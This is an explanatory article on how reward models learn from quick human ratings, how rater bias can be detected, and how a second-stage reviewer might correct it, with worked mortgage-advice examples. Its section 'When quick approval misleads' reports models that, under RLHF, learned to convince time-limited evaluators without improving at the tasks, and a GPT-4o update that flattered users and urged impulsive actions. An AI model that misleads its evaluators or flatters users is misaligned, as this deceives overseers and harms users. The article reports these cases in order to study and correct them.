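# Training a second-stage reviewer to correct quick human ratings in reward models

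## How a reward model learns from quick ratings

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on human judgements, mostly comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. They then use the scores to train the AI system itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process. Developers also fine-tune on example answers, and they can directly reward correct solutions where a program can check them, as in mathematics, so human comparisons matter most where no such check exists.

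Many of these comparisons are quick judgements, which a person makes in seconds or a few minutes, usually without research. The same person might choose differently after an hour of reading, or after following the advice and seeing how it turned out. A considered judgement is a rating made after more time, more evidence or experience of the consequences. A reviewer is a second model that reweights, changes or supplements the quick judgements, or the resulting scores, to bring the result closer to the considered judgements. The term is descriptive, and no established technique has that name. Ordinary training handles scattered mistakes well but mistakes that lean in one direction badly, so a reviewer's usefulness depends on which kind the quick judgements contain.

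### From comparison to policy

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to refinance a mortgage. The system writes two answers. Answer A is short, explains that the saving depends on the fees, and shows how to calculate it. Answer B is long and confident but leaves out the fees. A rater picks one. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes an early one at the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each rating to a binary label before training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. The label also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is correct. If both answers are wrong, it records only which one the rater found less bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*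 (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth like those in a mathematical dataset, because raters follow instructions, work under time pressure, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, then adjust the network until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. They then use the reward model to train another AI system, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

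This loop can push the policy towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the idealised case the best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

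Here x is the prompt and y an answer; π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y | x) is its probability after training. The reward model's score is r(x, y), λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A small λ means hard optimisation, with high-scoring answers crowding out the rest. (In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the symbol β stands for 1/λ. It has nothing to do with the β of the next few paragraphs.)

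Developers can shorten this process in two ways. In best-of-N selection, they leave the policy unchanged, draw N answers, and return the one with the highest score. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they use the preference pairs to update the policy directly, without a separate reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO alongside the reward-model approach.

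### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting scores out of choices takes an assumption about how people choose. Most reward models use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that analysts also apply to sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks A over B for the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The function logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

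The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a rater's choice follows the difference in reward. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very large β the rater almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. Doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is why Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave the parameter out. (They write it as a temperature, 1/β.) For the same reason, β can't be estimated from the labels alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating it requires calibration with a reward function the researcher already knows, and the common model assumes a value of 1.

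Training then consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss is

loss = −log logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

where log is the natural logarithm and "chosen" and "rejected" are the answers the rater did and did not pick. With β = 1, a model that scores the chosen answer 1.39 higher incurs a loss of 0.22. If it scores the chosen answer 1.39 lower, the loss is 1.61. Developers minimise the average over all pairs. If many raters label one pair and a share q of them picks A, the average loss is lowest when the formula's probability equals q, which means

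r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(q / (1 − q))

So the reward gap between two answers is the raters' split expressed on another scale. But real datasets seldom contain many labels for the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer typically enters a single comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from features it shares with other answers. If raters favour longer answers about mortgages, longer answers about pensions can get higher scores too.

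Sun and colleagues also state the formula's assumptions about raters. Every answer has a fixed true utility. A rater comparing two answers adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is centred on zero and is the same for all prompts and answers. Every rater may therefore be wrong, as long as raters are not wrong in the same direction.

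*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists further ways in which people's choices violate the model's assumptions. Their preferences can run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single set of scores can reproduce. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices don't show how. An 80% share for A may mean that everyone leans towards A, or that a fifth of raters firmly want B. Both problems would remain even if raters had unlimited time.

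### The mortgage example in numbers

With β = 1, suppose that raters who have worked through the fees with a calculator prefer A 80% of the time. This counts as their considered judgement because they had more time and evidence, though they have not experienced the consequences. The reward gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of A.

If mouse slips or lapses of attention randomly flip 20% of those labels, A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The gap shrinks to 0.75, but A still scores above B. Liu and colleagues model carelessness slightly differently, with a rater who either judges a pair properly or tosses a coin. If 40% of labels are coin tosses, A again ends up with 68%, because half of the tosses land on the right answer.

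Haste may instead reverse the order of the two answers. Suppose raters have twenty seconds, notice that B is longer and sounds more confident, and don't think of the fees. If 60% of them prefer B, the gap between A's score and B's is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the reward model ranks B higher.

The table shows the policy that results in each of the three cases, assuming the starting model gives only A and B, equally often.

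| Labels | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Policy gives A, λ = 1 | Policy gives A, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered (time and evidence) | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 0.75 | 68% | 95% |
| Hasty | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 16% |

Harder optimisation nearly repairs the damage from random flips but makes the damage from hasty ratings much worse. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a trait becomes more common under best-of-N selection or KL-penalised training when answers with that trait are over-represented at the top of the reward scale. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. This is exactly true for best-of-N selection. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gap between rewards also matters, as the λ = 1 column shows, but a wrong order does more harm.

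### Why more labels cure one kind of error only

Random errors in the ratings tend to average out because they favour neither kind of answer, but systematic errors do not, because they favour the same kind each time, for example longer answers.

If a fraction ε of labels flips at random, A's expected distance from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A small sample can still favor B by chance, but more labels make that less likely. At a 20% flip rate, the majority of 11 ratings of the mortgage pair goes to B about 10% of the time. With 101 ratings, that happens about once in ten thousand. A 20% flip rate is plausible, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found noise above that level in many datasets. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a larger case, in which simulated noise flipped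 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper's hypothesis is that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

When hasty ratings tend to favor the worse answer, collecting more of them makes the wrong result more certain. With 11 ratings, a majority still favors A, the better answer, about a quarter of the time by luck. With 101 ratings, this happens about 2% of the time.

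A dataset may mix hasty and careful labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for such mixtures. The paper is a hypothesis about raters under psychological strain, with illustrative numbers, but the same algebra applies to haste. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the observed share is p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the share without the shift. In the mortgage case, p₀ is 0.8 and δ is −0.4. When half the labels are hasty, 60% of labels favor A and the reward gap is 0.41. When more than three quarters are hasty, most labels favor B.

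Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish lean from correlation. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may err together, so a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not shift the average, whereas a lean shifts the average even when every rater works alone.

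Adjusting β can roughly account for random flips, but not for the errors in hasty ratings. With a true gap of 1.39, β = 0.54 gives the observed 68%. Getting the hasty 40% from the same gap would require β = −0.29, which describes a rater who systematically favors the worse answer, an absurd account of someone who is merely in a hurry. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes the same point about the biases it simulates, which no positive β can describe. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object to a fixed β on similar grounds, because it treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

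The deeper problem is that the error can't be detected from the quick labels alone. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, haste has added ln 6, or 1.79, to B's score relative to A's. If A is truly better by 1.39, this tilt produces the same choices as if B were truly better by 0.41 and there were no tilt. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond more quick labels of the same pair, such as considered judgements of some of the same pairs or prior knowledge of how haste misleads people. How far real ratings are biased is an empirical question, though Lambert names length, formatting and agreement with the user as suspected sources of bias.

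### Where a reviewer can act

A reviewer can adjust a label's weight, change the label itself, adjust the reward score, or work alongside the human rater. These methods come from separate lines of work, with different aims and vocabularies. We can compare them using ten hasty labels on the mortgage pair, four for A and six for B, where careful judgment would give eight for A and two for B. In each position, the reviewer would have to do something different to restore the careful split.

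A reviewer that acts on the weight leaves every label as it is and counts some of them less in the loss. To get back to 80%, each of the six votes for B must count one sixth as much as a vote for A. Halving the weight of all ten would leave the split at four to six and give other pairs more influence on the network. So the reviewer has to distinguish between choices and can't just mark the question as hard. Horter and colleagues take this approach, lowering β for choices that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also computes one weight per training pair, but it uses measurements of how the reward model's errors would respond to each pair, without a second model to judge the rater.

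Acting on the label is blunter. The reviewer would have to reverse four of the six votes for B, and each reversal is an overturn. It could also replace the yes-or-no label with a probability. Label smoothing, a standard remedy for noise that Liu and colleagues mention, also turns labels into probabilities, but its plain form pulls every label equally towards 50%, so it can move a 40% share closer to 50% but never past it.

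A reviewer can correct the reward score instead of the dataset. The reward model still learns the bias, but the reviewer lowers B's score by 1.79 relative to A's before the policy trains on it. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this type for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. Their correction penalizes answers that agree with the user. DPO has no separate reward score to adjust, so this type of reviewer can't be used with it.

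A reviewer working beside the rater might point out, before the choice is final, that B never mentions the fees. The human still decides, and the hope is that eight of ten would now pick A without being given a rule about which answer should win. Liu and colleagues list a related method, AI-based monitoring of annotations, among existing quality controls, but it checks whether raters' work meets a standard and need not help them while they choose.

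Methods in different positions may be designed for different goals. Horter and colleagues assume that the rater has a true preference which the bias obscures, and they try to recover it. Shapira and colleagues designed their penalty only to stop training from making the policy more sycophantic than the model it started from. A policy could fully meet that condition and still give the mortgage answer that leaves out the fees.

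## Finding out whether the ratings need correcting

A second-stage reviewer is worth building only if the quick ratings are systematically biased, and collecting more of the same ratings can't show whether they are. Developers can run five checks, listed here roughly from least to most expensive. They can show a rater the same item twice, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, record how long each rating takes, and have raters judge a sample again with no time limit. The first three catch unstable ratings, but a rater who makes the same mistake every time can pass them all. Only the untimed re-rating directly compares quick judgements with considered ones.

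### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues propose slipping duplicates into a rater's ordinary work and counting how often the two labels match. In their coin-toss model of carelessness, η is the share of items that a rater judges carefully. Careful raters also change their minds sometimes, so on carefully judged items the two labels differ with probability δ/2. The expected rate of agreement is

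agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the labels match 86% of the time. A developer who observes 86% needs a value for δ to calculate η. Assuming that careful raters never waver (δ = 0) would give η = 0.72 instead of 0.8.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items. This works poorly when the answers are close, because careful people then disagree for legitimate reasons. If a careful rater and the expert would each pick answer A 80% of the time, the formula in Liu and colleagues implies that the expert check needs about twelve times as many items as the duplicates for the same precision. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an idealised expert check needed 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce its errors to a reasonable level, and a rater may produce only 1,000 labels a week.

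Duplicates are cheap by comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. In their worked example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who is guessing. But with 20 repeats and the values above, the standard error on η is about 0.17, which is too large to distinguish a rater who is careful 80% of the time from one who is careful 95% of the time.

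The bigger problem is that the check misses raters who are careless in a consistent way. In the mortgage example, answer B is long and confident but leaves out the fees. A rater who glances at the two answers and always picks the longer one will pick B both times. The formula assumes that careless raters choose at random, so it treats this rater's 100% self-agreement as perfect care. Low agreement is ambiguous too, since it can come from guessing or from a comparison that really is close.

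### Changing the wording or the order

If ratings change when an item is reworded but its substance stays the same, raters are responding to something the reward model shouldn't learn. This test works only if the rewording strictly preserves the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but they reject a version of "Is this response accurate?" that adds "and complete", because completeness is a second criterion.

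A developer could test for the length bias in the mortgage example the same way, by cutting B to the length of A while keeping its claims and its omission. If B then loses its lead, length was responsible. This is an advantage over simply repeating the ratings, but it only finds biases that somebody thought to test. It also can't show that raters overlooked the missing fees, because both versions of B omit them.

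Another blind spot is that raters may interpret the question differently. One rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters to find such differences.

Swapping the order means showing the pair once with A first and once with B first. A rater who habitually picks the first answer will reverse their choice. Many developers could avoid the worst of this bias by randomising positions from the start, so that the habit adds random error but favours neither answer on average. Swapping can't detect a preference for length, though, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

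### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and reworded items in two existing datasets, PRISM, where people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used a text-embedding model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

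These headline rates are less reliable than they look. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. Many of the pairs counted as inconsistent may also not be. Of the 136 in PRISM, only 65 involved identical answers. In the others, the rater was scoring different text and may have had good reason to score it differently.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 observations, yet these count towards the 240.

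The three pairs that make the same request in different words are a cleaner test. Across their 281 observations, 70.8% of the scores stayed within 15 points, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. The pairs behaved quite differently from one another:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
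|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, but the averages hardly changed, because the movements went both ways. The reactor prompts produced about as many large movements, and there the average fell by 15 points. More raters would take care of the first problem and not the second. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might think that "ignoring alarms" sounds worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" for a reason.)

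For PRISM, the researchers also narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

- They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, in which the rater has no preference to report. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
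- Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same rater, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.
- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.
- The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The rater gave 63 and 85 to an AI system that agreed with a political statement.

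This sorting took a lot of judgement. The researchers considered the type of content, among other things, when assigning a category, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases with greetings and other small talk ended up as non-attitudes. They also selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the percentages describe inconsistent ratings, not ratings in general.

The study also doesn't isolate haste. Someone who skims could easily give a rating of 47 to a reply that repeats the prompt, but so could someone who is bored or has misunderstood the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. This counts against simple inattention as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out haste, because an attentive rater can still have too little time.

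### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

In the paper, rating errors tended toward lower harm scores. For each PluriHarms rater, the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistent ratings were only scatter around a common view, the two groups would have had similar averages.

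Part of the 13-point gap, though, could reflect a difference between strict raters and discriminating ones. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, and a rater who gives all of them 95 looks more consistent by this measure than one who carefully separates the mild from the severe.

The researchers then simulated a small annotation project, with five raters per prompt and a majority vote on whether the prompt scores above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that 17 labels flip when only the consistent raters vote and 11 flip when only the inconsistent raters vote. The 18.6% figure would fit both counts combined if there were about 150 prompts, or the 17 alone if there were about 91. If it combines both, removing the inconsistent raters changes only about 11% of the labels. Dropping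 half the raters at random would presumably flip some labels too, so a developer would want that comparison before acting on either figure.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering makes a better reward model. Both datasets contain scores, whereas reward models usually train on choices between two answers, and a 15-point change in a score may not reverse a choice. Demographics, political views and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so developers designing a reviewer can't screen out unreliable people in advance and would have to look at the ratings.

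### What a record of time can add

Preference datasets often include timestamps, and the gap between one judgement and the next roughly shows how long a rating took. This catches extreme cases, such as a rater spending four seconds on two long answers about refinancing, which is too little time to read them.

Rating speed is hard to interpret. Easy comparisons take less time, so the fastest ratings may well be the most accurate. A long gap can mean that the rater was reading carefully or taking a break. Comparing fast and slow ratings of the same pair removes differences in difficulty, but the ratings still come from different people, and the faster raters may have more experience. To find out how haste affects ratings, a developer has to assign time limits at random.

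Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also want to use timing records, to test their hypothesis that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that validate the user at once and are slow to move on to advice. If so, preferences should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate, or shift for many raters at once when working conditions change. The hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears once an analyst controls for the topic, the model version and any changes to the instructions.

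The paper contains no data on raters, and its planned pilot wouldn't collect any. The pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive training checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, and measure the emotional style of the answers. The prompts cover trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, with 50 of each. A good result would show that the measures are reliable and can distinguish different kinds of prompt, but not that strained raters caused the differences. The most direct test would follow individual raters as their exposure grows, but only the companies have the records it needs.

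Developers usually evaluate a reward model by testing how well it predicts preference labels that it didn't see in training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same raters under the same conditions, the test can't reveal an error the raters all share. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will do very well on labels from hasty raters who also favour them.

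### Why surviving random flips proves little

Reward models can withstand a surprising amount of label noise, so a developer might accept all this and still doubt that it matters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public preference datasets and four language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random in a growing share of the training pairs. Accuracy held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the reward model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations, though it kept only 79% in the worst one. The models are small and old by now, but the trend in the 2026 scaling study also survived when about a third of the labels were flipped.

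Shen and colleagues explain the result through the reward model's confidence. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins moved towards 50% but mostly stayed above it. Random flips had the same effect in the mortgage example, where the reward gap shrank but A stayed ahead. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so it barely changes.

Errors that favor one kind of answer affect a reward model very differently from random errors, even at the same error rate. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in exactly half of them. Random flips of 30% reverse about 15 labels in each half, so the longer answer still wins 50 times and length doesn't predict the label. If hasty raters also get 30 labels wrong, but only by choosing a longer answer that is worse, the longer answer wins 80 times. In the 50 pairs where the shorter answer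 is better, 60% of the labels are then wrong, and a reward model that learns from them will tend to rank those pairs backwards.

Much smaller leans can matter once a policy trains on the scores. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shift in raters' choices from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With the stronger optimisation from the mortgage example (λ = 0.25), this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.6.

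The flip test can help to compare how much random error different datasets contain. When Shen and colleagues added noise, reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset lost confidence faster than most, which may mean that its labels were noisier to begin with. The test cannot detect a shared preference for long answers, because that preference would be present in the test labels too.

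### When quick approval misleads

Two well-known cases suggest that the gap between quick approval and quality can grow during training, although neither measures it cleanly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF made models better at convincing time-limited evaluators but no better at the tasks, which were answering questions about stories and writing programs. In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct, and correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. So evaluators can miss real improvements as well as reward false ones.

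Other researchers later re-ran the published code and found serious problems with the story task. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, a few hundred words, which was usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model saw none of the story. When the critics supplied the full text, used a newer model and prompted it to reason step by step, accuracy rose along with the reward. They tried this in only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check it. Some raters do work that way, but a model that can't see the story can do little except make up a plausible answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

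The other case comes from ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these effects and says the rollback began on 28 April. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

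Much of that feedback came from very quick judgements. According to the follow-up post, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, says that some testers found the model slightly "off" before the launch, but the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Those tests also relied on users' evaluations, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that people enjoyed at first but would have thought worse of later.

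OpenAI adjusted the model's default personality in the same update, so we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs data contributed. ChatGPT users judging their own conversations also differ from paid raters comparing two answers. Still, both cases give developers a reason to check ratings of the current policy's answers as well as those in the original dataset, because training may have produced new answers that appeal to quick raters in ways the old ones didn't.

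### Rating a sample again without a time limit

The most direct check is to have raters redo a sample of their quick ratings with no time limit. The sample should be random, because picking only the pairs on which raters disagreed would leave out mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Raters also shouldn't see their first choices, because people like to be consistent.

This check needs a comparison group because, as the PRISM scores suggest, some raters would change their minds on a second look even under the original time limit. A developer can randomly assign half the sample to a second quick rating and the other half to an untimed one. If untimed raters reverse 30% of their choices and quick raters reverse 25%, extra time accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the 30% reversal rate.

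The direction of the reversals matters more than their number. Suppose the longer answer wins 50 of 100 untimed re-ratings. Random errors in the original labels should then have gone both ways about equally often. If 30 choices change, 15 in each direction, the quick labels were noisy but didn't favor either length. If 24 change from the longer answer to the shorter and 6 change the other way, the quick raters had chosen the longer answer 68 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 samples.

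An untimed rating is a considered judgement only in the sense that the rater had more time. Someone who doesn't know that refinancing has fees may study both answers for half an hour and still choose B. A further group could get a calculator and a list of typical fees, which would separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence. (Whether every rater has a settled preference for these checks to uncover is another matter, and the non-attitudes in PRISM give some reason for doubt.)

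If few choices change beyond normal variation, developers can leave the labels as they are. If many change but in no consistent direction, buying more quick labels is probably simpler than training a reviewer. If the changes mostly go in one direction, that supports training a reviewer, and the pairs whose choices reversed could be its first training examples.

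## Deciding what the corrected judgement should be

A rater who reverses a choice after half an hour of study may still be wrong. A developer who trains a reviewer on such reversals assumes that the later judgement is correct. The developer could instead train the reviewer to predict what the rater thinks after living with the consequences, what an expert would say, what a written standard requires, or what the rater would conclude after ideal reflection. These targets can disagree about the same pair of answers, and collecting more ratings won't settle which one to use.

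### Why ratings can't separate error from preference

In the mortgage example, hasty raters choose the long answer B 60% of the time, although only A covers the fees. Suppose a developer collects ratings of many different pairs and finds that they fit a simple rule:

log-odds of choosing an answer = 1.39 (if only this answer covers the fees) + 1.79 (if it is the longer one)

The same amounts count against an answer when they apply to its rival. If both answers cover the fees, the longer one wins 86% of the time. If they are equally long, the one that covers the fees wins 80% of the time. In the original pair, one term favours A and the other favours B, which gives A its 40%. With enough pairs, the developer can estimate both numbers as precisely as they like.

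The 1.79 may mean that raters like long answers, that they care only about accuracy and take length as a sign of it, or a mix of the two. These explanations predict the same choices on every pair but require different corrections. If the whole 1.79 is preference, the reviewer should leave A at 40%. If it is all error, A should get 80%, and if it is half of each, 62%.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is all the reasoning and bias that turns wants into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The result holds even if we know exactly what the person would do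 in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the person wants precisely the actions they take and is perfectly rational. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. So "likes accurate answers and usually manages to pick them" is about as simple as "hates accurate answers and usually fails to avoid them". (This part of the argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The one-line proof doesn't.)

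Ordinary reward modelling avoids the problem by assuming an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a positive β, raters are more likely to choose what they want, so any consistent tendency in their choices counts as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because it concerns what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone can't supply it. Adding a reviewer still requires a normative assumption, but a more plausible one than "quick choices show what people want".

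### Looking behind the choice

Extra data can help if it shows how a person reached a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win Bob's money, and call because she judges the odds from the cards. Or she may have the opposite goal of losing to Bob to flatter him, and call because his confident play has convinced her that he has the better hand. Reading Alice's decision procedure would show whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided that its parts mean what they appear to mean.

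For ratings, a developer could tell raters which answers cover the fees and measure how much length still affects their ratings. If the effect drops from 1.79 to 0.30, most of it probably came from a mistaken belief about accuracy, and the remaining 0.30 looks like taste. This still assumes that informed choices show what people want, which most people would accept. It also assumes that the notice didn't make raters care about fees more than they otherwise would, which depends on its wording.

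### Modelling what the rater believed

A developer can sometimes use a rater's mistaken belief to interpret the rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats a rater's choice as based on what the rater believed the answers were like, whereas an ordinary reward model treats it as based on the answers as they really are.

Suppose raters care only about whether an answer covers the fees. After twenty seconds they are 60% confident that A does and 90% confident that B does, because B looks so thorough. If w is the value they place on covering the fees, the observed reward gap between A and B is

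w × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.41

so w is about 1.35. The developer knows that A covers the fees and B doesn't, so the corrected gap is 1.35 × (1 − 0) = 1.35, and A should win 79% of the time. With the belief model, votes for the answer that leaves out the fees become evidence that raters care about fees.

The calculation works only if the figures for raters' beliefs are right, and those figures have to come from something other than the raters' choices. If raters knew that B left out the fees and liked it anyway, the calculation gets their preference backwards. Asking raters what they think each answer covers would be an easy way to check.

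Even a correct belief model can leave some ambiguity. In an example from Lang and Forré, raters who assume that every program they see is secure would make the same choices whether they cared about security a great deal or not at all, so the developer couldn't tell which. In general, the raters' feedback can't distinguish two reward functions that agree about everything the raters believed the AI system did but disagree about what it actually did. Lang and Forré describe this ambiguity exactly and prove that it vanishes for belief models they call "complete". Roughly, in a complete model any difference in values that affects the true scores would also have affected the raters' feedback.

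Nobody has a full description of what raters believe about a long answer. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement so that a developer can use a broader model, as long as it can express whatever the true belief model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, but they have not tested this.

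### Five possible targets

Each target comes with its own normative assumption about whose judgement counts and under what conditions.

| Target | How a developer gets a label | Main cost | Whose judgement it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, more time | An untimed second rating, with or without evidence to consult | Minutes or hours of paid work per pair | The rater's |
| Same rater, after the consequences | A follow-up once the rater has acted, or a rating after a simulated outcome | A wait of days to years, or a simulator worth trusting | The rater's, given the outcome they saw |
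| Expert | A specialist rates the pair | Specialist pay, and a small supply of specialists | The expert's |
| Written standard | A person or a model applies a document | Writing and revising the document, then little per label | The document's writers, as the person or model interprets it |
| Ideal reflection | A model extrapolates from judgements people can make | No true label to check the forecast against | A hypothetical rater's, and in practice partly the model's |

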